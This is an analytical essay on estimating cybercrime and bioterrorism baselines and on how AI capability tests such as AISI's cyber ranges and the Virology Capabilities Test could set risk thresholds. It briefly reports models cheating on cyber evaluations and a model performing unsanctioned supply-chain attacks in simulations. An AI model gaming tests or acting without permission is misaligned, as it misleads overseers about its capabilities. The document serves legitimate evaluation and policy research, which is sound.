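Most of the gap comes from geography and under-reporting. The complaints are mainly American, and in 2016 the head of the FBI's complaint centre thought that only 10% to 12% of American victims filed one. Lukosiute and colleagues show that correcting for both, by multiplying the 2024 figure by 10 for unreported crime and by 3.8 for the rest of the world, would give $631 billion. That is more than their own total, even though the FBI counts mostly direct losses and leaves out the cost of prevention and most of the clean-up.

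This correction could easily be too large. People who lose a lot of money are probably more likely to report it, which would make unreported losses smaller on average than reported ones. If victims reported 90% of losses, the global figure would be only about $70 billion. Some reported money is also recovered. Security Point Break (2026) reports that in 2025 the FBI froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in one group of fraud cases.

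The FBI's figures are more useful for tracking change over time, but they don't show what caused it. Reported losses rose by 26% in 2025. Complaints rose by 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The average loss per complaint therefore rose by only about 7%. Complaints may have increased because criminals found more victims or because a larger share of victims came forward.

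The increases a threshold is supposed to catch are much smaller. An extra $1 billion of harm is 0.2% of $500 billion, and a change of that size would not be visible in a series that moves by 26% in a year. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect modest AI-driven increases directly in the totals, even after the fact.

### What is missing below the total

Modeling AI's effect requires knowing which attacks cause the damage, and a total doesn't show this. The ten rows in the calculation by Anterola and colleagues were chosen to add up to $500 billion, so they aren't evidence of how the damage is actually divided among attacks.

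The choice of inputs affects the estimate of AI's added harm even when a row's baseline harm stays the same. For ransomware and network takeovers at large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion. Assuming 100,000 attempts and a 25% success rate would give the same total, so an estimate of total damage can't show which inputs are right. Their AI scenario adds 10% more attempts, and these extra attempts succeed 60% of the time, the rate from the simulated attack. This adds $12 billion of harm with the original inputs and $24 billion with the alternative ones.

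The two rows that cover ransomware add up to $155 billion, which is also far above recorded losses. The FBI received about 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32.3 million, according to Security Point Break. Multiplying by 38, as before, gives only about $1.2 billion. The FBI warns that its figure is too low because many victims leave out downtime and repairs, and the rows include other kinds of intrusion. Even so, the rows' total is more than a hundred times larger, so the records provide almost no support for it.

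Better data exist, but many different organisations hold them.

| Data | Who holds them | What they could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | Governments, statistical agencies and academics | The share of people or businesses affected, and their average loss | Few respondents have suffered any one serious crime |
| Insurance claims | Insurers | The cost of individual incidents | They leave out uninsured victims |
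| Ransom payments | Companies that trace cryptocurrency, such as Chainalysis | Money reaching known criminal accounts | They miss other forms of payment and the cost of disruption |
| Breach records | Affected companies and commercial databases, such as Advisen | The cost of large incidents | Databases favour severe and well-publicised cases |
| Security logs | Security companies and large online services | The number of attempts, including failed ones | Each company sees only its own customers |

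Only the security logs could show how many attacks fail. Anterola and colleagues also hope that the incident reports required by SB 53 and the EU's AI Act will help in time.

A crime's revenue can be hard to estimate even when investigators know a good deal about the crime. Criminal groups hold people captive, mostly in Southeast Asia, and force them to run online scams. Lukosiute and colleagues start from estimates of 370,000 to 500,000 captives. If each captive brings in the monthly quota that escaped workers describe, $25,000 to $50,000, the groups earn $111 billion to $300 billion a year. If a captive is instead worth roughly the price at which the groups sell or ransom people, the figure is between $0.7 billion and $35 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues suspect the true figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion.

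Given these problems, they suggest no longer using the grand total to detect AI's effect. Researchers would instead choose a representative set of crimes and watch for signs of AI in each, such as AI-written code in malicious software or changes in how many workers scam operations hire. A standing panel of specialists would then judge whether the evidence indicates, say, a 20% increase in damage from that type of crime. This seems more promising than waiting for the total to change, although the panel would still need a baseline for each crime.

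### The record of biological attacks

Terrorists and other private actors have carried out few known biological attacks, and these have been small. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning, and nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, none of which is known to have killed anyone. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax in the United States, killing five people and infecting 17 others.

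These cases involve different kinds of attacker, agent and method, so an average across them would mean little. None of them started an epidemic, the outcome that worries most experts. Anterola and colleagues call the base rate of successful, sophisticated attacks "effectively zero" in the modern era. That fairly describes the record, but even a record with no such attacks couldn't show that there is no risk.

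A period without attacks can put an upper limit on the annual risk. Suppose there has been no mass-casualty biological attack for 50 years, and the chance of one, p, was the same every year. The probability of 50 years without an attack is then (1 − p)⁵⁰. If p were 10%, this probability would be about 0.5%, so we can rule out a risk that high with some confidence. If p were 2%, it would be 36%, so 50 years without an attack wouldn't be surprising.

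The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clear record would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 5.8%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clear years, which here gives 6%.

An annual risk of 5.8% would mean an attack every 17 years on average. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but that judgement rests on how difficult such attacks are, because the record alone can't rule it out. Lowering the limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 years without an attack. The record also does little to distinguish between more realistic values. The chance of fifty years without an attack is 86% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 47% if it is 1.5%, so the evidence favours the lower figure by less than two to one.

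All of this assumes that the risk is constant. If biology has become easier to misuse, the quiet decades before that change are even weaker evidence about the risk today.

Detecting an increase would be even harder. Suppose AI doubled the annual risk from 0.3% to 0.6%. One attack would be weak evidence of the change, because it could also have happened at the old rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, observers would have to wait long enough to expect about nine attacks at the old rate. That would take about 3,000 years at 0.3% a year, and about 150 years even if the risk had started at 6% a year.

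### Forecasts in place of a record

Because there is so little to count, researchers have asked people to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 forecasters. The forecasters considered human-caused biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

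In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that risk would change if language models gained certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain protections. "Human-caused" seems to cover accidents as well as attacks, so the estimates don't measure the risk of terrorism alone.

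The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the baseline risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI systems reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

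In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti, who also worked on the cybercrime estimate, uses historical cases and expert judgement to model attacks by lone individuals. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack is 0.15%, and that it would rise to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. That increase would add 12,000 expected deaths, or about $100 billion of harm. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

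GovAI's summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different numbers for nearly the same scenario, with the probability of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion of damage. Dividing the deaths by the change in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic in the first version and about 2 million in the second. The second has fewer expected deaths but more damage because it values a death at about $12 million, compared with about $8 million in the first. Neither the severity of the epidemic nor the value placed on a death depends on what an AI system can do.

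These forecasts are difficult to check. A year without an epidemic has a 99.7% chance under one forecast and a 98.5% chance under the other, so it is little evidence against either. Researchers can test forecasters only on questions that can be answered sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares earlier predictions with the results of a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology.

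After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates fell into a noticeably narrower range after they also saw one another's forecasts. Their response to the evidence is encouraging, but their agreement is harder to interpret because people who read the same results and forecasts tend to converge whether or not they are right.

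### Whether these estimates can anchor a threshold

For cyber, a baseline estimate of annual damage makes it possible to convert a limit in dollars into a percentage increase in crime, and vice versa. Lukosiute and colleagues note that an extra $100 billion a year, roughly where OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins, would take a 20% increase from a baseline of $500 billion. But at the bottom of their interval, $100 billion, AI would have to double cybercrime to add that much, while at the top, $1 trillion, a 10% increase would be enough. A limit set as a percentage is just as uncertain in dollars, since a 10% increase could mean anything from $10 billion to $100 billion. The estimate is good enough to show that an extra $1 billion would be an increase of at most 1%, but not how much AI help would produce that increase.

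For biology, forecasts might link test results to levels of risk. In the follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants judged that a human-caused outbreak would become twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. A developer could base a threshold on that forecast, but the number of deaths a doubling adds depends on the baseline. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, doubling the risk adds 30 expected deaths a year if the annual baseline is 0.03%, 300 if it is 0.3%, and 3,000 if it is 3%. All three baselines are compatible with 50 years without an attack.

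The forecasts also cover only some of the harms the law addresses. An attack that killed 5,000 people would far exceed SB 53's benchmark of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it would not count towards the 0.3%. A developer can reasonably use that figure to justify precautions, as long as it presents the figure as expert opinion and revises it when new trial results come out. The figure is a much weaker basis for a threshold that binds every company, because a company could prefer a baseline ten times lower and nobody could prove it wrong.

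## Cyber capability: what simulated attacks measure

To set a cyber threshold, a developer needs a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators can make these tests more realistic than tests in biology, because they can build a small company network and let a model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built several of these test networks, called cyber ranges. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on one called The Last Ones, and they use the same simulated attack for two rows of their dollar estimate.

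### A network takeover in 32 steps

The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. Experts built vulnerabilities into it and arranged them in a 32-step chain that ends with the attacker controlling the whole network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from outside.

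A run counts as a completion only if the model finishes all 32 steps before its budget runs out. By that measure, a model that stops at step 31 does no better than one that stops at step 2, so AISI also reports the average number of steps completed.

The budget is 100 million tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of a word. In July 2026, AISI put the cost of a full run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

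Models get further with larger token budgets. A model that reaches a dead end can use its remaining tokens to look elsewhere or retry a failed step, and a chain of 32 steps has many places to get stuck. Anterola and colleagues cite a March 2026 study of the range by Folkerts and colleagues, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues describe this as a rise in the success rate, but no model had completed the range by March, so the gain was presumably in the number of steps completed. A 59% gain would take a model from 10 steps to about 16.

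The 100-million limit is a convention that attackers don't have to follow. At the price of Opus 4.6, ten times the budget would cost about $850, which is little to a criminal group that expects a ransom.

### Results and conflicting counts

The table shows the main results, with the exact 95% interval for each completion rate. All runs had the full budget except GPT-4o's, which had 10 million tokens.

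| Model | Average steps | Completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | about 11 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5, first count | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, May count | – | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

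Mythos Preview appears twice because AISI tested two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its development. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April) reports that the first checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May) reports that the newer one completed it in six of ten. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The first checkpoint had failed to finish Cooling Tower.

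Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 as two of ten runs, and OpenAI gave the same number in the system card it published with the model. In May, AISI gave three of ten without explaining the change. It may have run the test again or rescored a run. A difference of one run in ten could easily be due to chance.

Anterola and colleagues mix results from different dates. They compare the newer count of six full completions for Mythos Preview with the older count of two for GPT-5.5, which rises to three in the May figures. They also list an average of 22 steps for the newer Mythos checkpoint, but that number almost certainly belongs to the first checkpoint. Ten runs averaging 22 steps would total 220, and the six full completions would account for 192 of them. The four failed runs would then have averaged only seven steps, fewer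 than Opus 4.5 completes.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, got about as far as Opus 4.5. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier.

### What ten attempts can show

The intervals in the table come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from the probability of each possible number of successes. For two successes in ten attempts, it excludes any true success rate so low that two or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and any rate so high that two or fewer would also occur less than 2.5% of the time. The resulting interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

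A score of zero is also weak evidence that a model can't complete the range. A model that completes it 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, and a model with a 5% rate would do so 60% of the time. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex as below 5%. They count 15 runs for Opus 4.5 and ten for GPT-5.3-Codex, but by April AISI had run each model with the full budget only five times.

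Small samples also make it hard to compare models. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were equally capable and two of their twenty runs succeeded, both successes would belong to GPT-5.5 about 24% of the time, so two completions against none is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better. The average of 22 steps against 16 is more informative because it includes the progress made in every run. The newer Mythos checkpoint's completions are enough to show that it is better than Opus 4.6, since a split of six to none would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The improvement between the two Mythos checkpoints is less certain, because if they were equally capable, a split of six to three or wider in favour of the newer one would occur 18% of the time.

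More runs would solve much of this. If a model failed 59 runs in a row, a tester could say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below 5%. At $85 a run, that would cost about $5,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Even thousands of runs would measure success only on this network. The intervals show how much a model's results vary from run to run, but not how much they would vary from company to company. Murray and colleagues decided against building their ransomware model around one typical network, partly because a single network can't represent the variety that attackers meet.

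### A trigger set at the first success

Anterola and colleagues propose a precise trigger, a completion rate distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the budget, the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance. The trigger would be met if the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval was above zero, which is meant to keep the verdict from depending on "a single noisy draw".

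The condition doesn't achieve this. Any success puts the lower bound above zero, because a model that could never complete the range would not have completed it once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of 0.25%, and one in a hundred gives 0.025%. The condition therefore only requires one success, so a single lucky run can trigger it.

Letting a single success set off the trigger also makes the outcome depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 2% would set it off 18% of the time in ten attempts and 87% of the time in a hundred. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could register a small number of attempts. Fixing the number in advance helps only if every company has to use the same one.

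A lower bound guards against luck only if it has to exceed some success rate above zero. With ten attempts, a lower bound above 5% requires at least three successes.

| True completion rate | Chance of at least one success in ten | Chance of at least three successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 0.01% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% |

Luck alone would almost never trigger the stricter rule, but the rule would miss a model with a 20% success rate two times out of three. The result for GPT-5.5 would also depend on which count is right, since three successes would be enough and two would not. Anterola and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no rule because any specific rate would need defending. That is a fair point, and for a rule that triggers safeguards, a false alarm is probably less harmful than a miss. An even better rule would require the safeguards unless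 the developer shows that the rate is below an agreed limit, so that running only a few attempts would count against the developer.

Models can also pass a test by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds an unintended shortcut through a range may appear to have carried out the attack. Confidence intervals don't reveal this, so someone has to read the record of what the model did.

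The trigger is of limited use for newer models because two models had already set it off by spring 2026. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for finding vulnerabilities autonomously and for attacking hardened targets (systems with strong defences). But The Last Ones, the test they name for complete attacks, has no hardened targets.

### Why the estimates of 60% and 8.4% differ

The 60% is the newer Mythos checkpoint's completion rate. The 8.4% is the product of these values, which Anterola and colleagues took from the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues:

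| Stage | Chance of success | Part of The Last Ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | No, the model starts inside |
| Running the attacker's own code | 50% | Yes |
| Gaining higher permissions | 70% | Yes |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | Yes |
| Gathering data | 90% | Yes |
| Copying the data out | 85% | Yes |
| Causing the damage or getting paid | 80% | No, the range ends with the takeover |
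| All seven stages | 8.4% | |

Reconnaissance, the first stage, has a value of 100%, so it doesn't affect the product. Without the two stages that the range doesn't include, the product is 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 17%. That reduces the gap from a factor of seven to about three and a half.

Chance probably doesn't explain the rest. If the true rate were 17%, six or more completions in ten would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The first checkpoint had three completions, and three or more would occur about a quarter of the time, so there would be little left to explain if Anterola and colleagues had used that result.

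The remaining gap also looks smaller when the stages are compared one at a time. A five-stage attack has a 17% chance of success if each stage succeeds 70% of the time, and a 59% chance if each succeeds 90% of the time. An estimate of 70% per stage for real companies and a result of 90% per stage on a vulnerable practice network could both be about right.

There are good reasons to expect such a difference. Murray and colleagues modelled attacks on real businesses, some of which detect and remove intruders. If Anterola and colleagues took the values from the version of the model without AI, the 8.4% also describes unaided human criminals, and some of the gap would be the advantage of using capable AI. The attacks also differ. The hardest parts of The Last Ones are moving between machines and copying data out, whereas Murray and colleagues expected AI to help most with getting in and running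 code.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often Mythos Preview would succeed against a real company. The 60% applies to an attacker who is already inside a weakly defended network, and is probably too high for most businesses. The 8.4% would be the more natural starting point for ransomware, but it is the same whichever model is tested.

### Networks with defenders

AISI says its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, vulnerable company networks on its own once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

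Most company thresholds are about defended targets. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets". Meta's threshold, as quoted by Jackson and colleagues, is the automated takeover of a corporate network that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in. A model could complete The Last Ones every time without meeting Meta's threshold.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to cyber tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers some early evidence on how models perform against them, using an open set of ranges that other researchers can rerun. AI agents completed a fair share of the attacks, but their results varied between repeated runs. They overlooked less obvious ways in and often failed after the initial break-in. They also triggered honeypots (decoys that expose an intruder) and left other warning signs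 for defenders.

An attacker who sets off alarms may still succeed if nobody is watching, so the effect of these mistakes depends on the target. Running the same model on The Last Ones with and without defenders would measure this effect most cleanly. AISI says it plans ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

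### Other cyber benchmarks

Most cyber benchmarks cover one part of an attack. In Cybench's capture-the-flag challenges, the model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them in May 2024 and that the best model now solves around 93%, which leaves little room to show further progress.

BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair real flaws that companies paid outside researchers for reporting. Its best published scores are low. Anterola and colleagues report at most five of 47 tasks solved on the first try, and Murray and colleagues report a score of up to 12.5% for a 2025 OpenAI system. These scores seem to come from older models, so the benchmark may look difficult mainly because nobody has published newer results.

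CyberGym tests whether a model can produce a working demonstration of a known flaw in real software. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best score on its full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%, but OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own testing software. The two results differ in tasks, set-up and probably the age of the model, so a threshold of "50% on CyberGym" would mean little unless it specified all of these.

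AISI's own collection of shorter tasks is also becoming too easy to test the strongest models. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

### The evidence that Astra reached Critical

Besides the internal evaluations and expert assessments that OpenAI cited, some evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes from Irregular, an outside security company that tested the model in cooperation with OpenAI. Its largest test, FrontierCyber, consists of tasks on current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prepared route to a solution. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

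| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Chance can't plausibly account for the overall improvement across 226 challenges. The difficulty labels are less convincing, because the older model did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so it is hard to say how far Astra is from solving an Elite challenge.

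Astra also found several zero-days, which are flaws that nobody had previously reported. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a browser, although Irregular had switched off a protective layer that ordinary users would have. In a separate set of multi-stage operations, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%. Its score for evading detection, the skill most relevant to a defended network, barely changed, from 51% to 52%.

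A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in two ways, by exploiting unknown flaws or by carrying out novel attacks, and both require hardened targets. Astra's zero-days were in real, widely used products, so they are evidence that it meets part of the first criterion. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its results clearly support OpenAI's High level but do not show that Astra is Critical. OpenAI may have stronger internal evidence, or it may use "hardened" less strictly than Irregular does.

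Other outsiders can check only part of this. AISI reported in late September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a victim through its suppliers) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This finding is mainly about what Astra tends to do without permission. As of late October, AISI's blog listed no result for Astra on The Last Ones that could be compared with those of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

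Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the affected products and is withholding the technical details for now. Once the flaws are fixed and public, other researchers can confirm that they were real and judge their severity. They would also need the records of Astra's runs to confirm that it found the flaws without human help.

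## Biological capability: which stages the tests cover

Evaluators can't build a biological version of a cyber range, because a realistic end-to-end test would mean making a weapon. Instead they test models on parts of the work, mostly with written questions. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, each with its own main barrier:

1. Planning means choosing an approach and working out the steps. The barrier is information.
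2. Acquisition means obtaining the materials. The barriers are physical access and the checks that suppliers make.
3. Modification means changing the properties of a biological agent, which takes practical laboratory skill.
4. Preparation means putting the material into a usable form, which also takes practical skill.
5. Delivery means exposing people to it. The barriers are physical and operational.
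6. Evasion means getting past screening and avoiding detection. The barriers are institutions, such as public health agencies.

Most of the tests cover planning and modification, and none of those Anterola and colleagues list is specific to delivery. They say preparation and delivery could have the most serious consequences, but researchers haven't agreed on how to test AI assistance with either stage.

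The scheme also leaves out producing enough material, which is one stage of the five-stage OpenAI process it was derived from. Anterola and colleagues replaced that stage with modification. A novice who used a known agent wouldn't need to modify it but would still need to produce it, so the scheme fits the thresholds for novel weapons better than those for known ones. Several of the tests they place under modification are about general laboratory problems, which would come up in production too.

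### What the tests measure

The most widely used test is the Virology Capabilities Test, created by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its newest scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which also covers a test of evading DNA screening. The other entries in the table are from the comparison by Anterola and colleagues.

| Test | Stage | Task | Expert score | Latest model score | Saturated? |
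|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Modification | Solve practical problems in virology laboratories | 21.6% | About 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | No |
| Long-form planning questions | Planning | Write detailed answers about the stages of an attack | – | Near the maximum since 2025 | Yes |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Planning to modification | Find the fault in a laboratory procedure | – | Approaching the maximum | Nearly |
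| TroubleshootingBench | Modification and preparation | Solve problems that call for laboratory experience | – | – | No |
| Sequence design | Modification | Predict and design how a biological sequence will function | Human participants set the scale | Above the 75th percentile (Mythos Preview) | No |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | Acquisition and evasion | Get around software that screens DNA orders | – | 69.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | No |

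In the multi-select version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a test-taker must pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so partly correct answers get no credit. That helps explain why experts score only about 22%. GPT-4o scored roughly 30% in 2024, and GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in April 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61%, nearly three times the expert score. SecureBio got about the same result on a newer version of the test with fewer shortcuts, so the model is probably not just exploiting clues in the questions. The score leaves out questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

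A model could still gain 39 points on this test, so it isn't saturated in the usual sense. But if a threshold depends on whether a model matches experts, models reached that level some time ago. Anterola and colleagues treat expert-level performance as a precondition that models have already met. It is much harder to say how a rise from 61% to 80% would affect harm. The closest answer comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's study, in which experts expected a higher risk of an epidemic if AI matched a top team of virologists on this test, among other abilities. The study doesn't forecast how the risk would change at higher levels of ability.

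OpenAI built the long-form planning questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. GPT-5 reached the ceiling on all five of OpenAI's stages in 2025. Anterola and colleagues still count the questions only as a test of planning. That seems right, because a good written answer about delivery doesn't show that anyone could carry it out.

Models appear much weaker at planning novel threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading pandemic scientists questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The scientists concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. They used simple, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so the result is weaker evidence of what an expert could get out of the model.

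ProtocolQA began as part of FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, a 2024 collection of 2,457 questions meant to test the ability to do research tasks as well as knowledge. OpenAI made a version with open-ended answers, which are harder to guess. It later added TroubleshootingBench, which no other company has adopted. OpenAI's 2025 models generally beat the median expert on its troubleshooting tests but fell short of the answers experts reached together.

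Specialised software used to have a clear advantage over chatbots in sequence design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models can now design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets, although specialised models helped supply sequences and select candidates. Anthropic treats success at sequence design as a necessary but not sufficient early indicator for its threshold on novel weapons, since a design made on a computer still has to work in a living system.

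The screening test covers a barrier that is partly software, so an AI agent can attack it directly. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's earlier 72.8%. Neither score shows whether a real supplier would have filled the order.

Newer models no longer improve on every test. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than earlier models on some knowledge tests and worse on others, including one on molecular biology. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the same system card, notes that scores on OpenAI's tests for its High level fell slightly. OpenAI still rates the model High in biology and chemistry.

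### Why no single test is enough

Anterola and colleagues conclude that no biological test meets three conditions at once: it is unsaturated, meaning models can still improve on it; it has been validated across companies; and it covers an attack from end to end. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two, since it is unsaturated and both OpenAI and Anthropic use it, but it covers only a small part of an attack. The planning questions are saturated. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole chain, but outsiders can't repeat them.

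They contrast this with cyber, but they are too generous in saying that The Last Ones meets all three conditions. The simulated attack starts inside the network and ends before the attacker gets paid, so it isn't end to end either, and their own assessment notes that nobody has independently replicated the results. The main difference is that a cyber evaluator can run many stages in sequence and see where the model fails, whereas in biology a model's score on one test doesn't depend on whether it passed the test for the previous stage.

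It would be dangerous to publish an end-to-end biological test that others could freely repeat, so this gap may never close completely. The realistic alternative is to test each stage with harmless substitutes and estimate how the stages combine. Anterola and colleagues also call for experts to estimate AI's effect at each stage, using a baseline and a method that several companies accept. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this for the EU's AI Act.

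### Whether physical bottlenecks make knowledge harmless

Models do best on knowledge questions, but much of an attack requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill. A common reassuring argument is that better knowledge can't matter much as long as the physical stages stay difficult. Anterola and colleagues argue similarly that even very large gains in planning may not substantially raise the chance of a complete attack.

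Suppose planning succeeds 50% of the time, laboratory work succeeds 1% of the time, and nothing else can go wrong. The attack then succeeds 0.5% of the time. Raising planning from 50% to 100% doubles this to 1%, and so does raising laboratory work from 1% to 2%. Knowledge gains can therefore increase the risk even when another stage is harder. However, planning can at most double from 50%, while laboratory work could in principle improve a hundredfold from 1%.

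How much this limits the danger depends on how well people could plan without AI, and nobody has measured that. If a novice had only a 5% chance of producing a workable plan, perfect advice would make success 20 times as likely. Advice can also help at several stages, and modest improvements at each can produce a large overall increase. If an attack had five stages, each with a 40% chance of success, and better advice raised each to 60%, the overall chance would rise from about 1% to 7.8%.

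Anterola and colleagues build the bottleneck argument into their specification for a future biological threshold. A model would meet it if expert estimates showed the overall chance of success rising by an agreed factor, such as two, and if the model's help were concentrated in acquisition, preparation and delivery. The second condition is meant to exclude planning gains that leave the overall chance unchanged, but the first condition already excludes them. The second would change the result only if better planning had raised the overall chance by the agreed factor, and then it would wrongly keep the threshold from being met.

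Acquisition and delivery can each be done by more than one route, which can make them weaker bottlenecks. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success, and the attacker can try all three, the stage succeeds about 5.9% of the time. If AI help raised one route to 50% and left the other two unchanged, the stage would succeed about 52% of the time.

Smaller improvements from AI have less effect when a stage has several routes. Doubling one of the three from 2% to 4% raises the stage's chance of success only to 7.8%, an increase of about a third. The routes may also fail together, because someone who lacks the skill for one probably lacks it for the others. Anterola and colleagues regard the number of real alternatives as an open question for experts and think it probably depends on the attacker.

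### The dispute over hands-on skill

Much of the bottleneck argument rests on tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing laboratory work. Sceptics doubt that a chatbot can supply it, because a novice may not notice that something has gone wrong, or may describe the problem too badly for even a good adviser to help. Sceptics can also point to a 2025 trial by the organisation Active Site, in which novices with AI models did not do significantly better overall than novices with only the internet.

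But the term covers both unwritten practical knowledge and manual skill. An expert can put the unwritten knowledge into words, such as the usual cause of a certain failure. The Virology Capabilities Test is meant to capture this knowledge, and models now far outscore experts on the test, but a written test can't measure manual skill.

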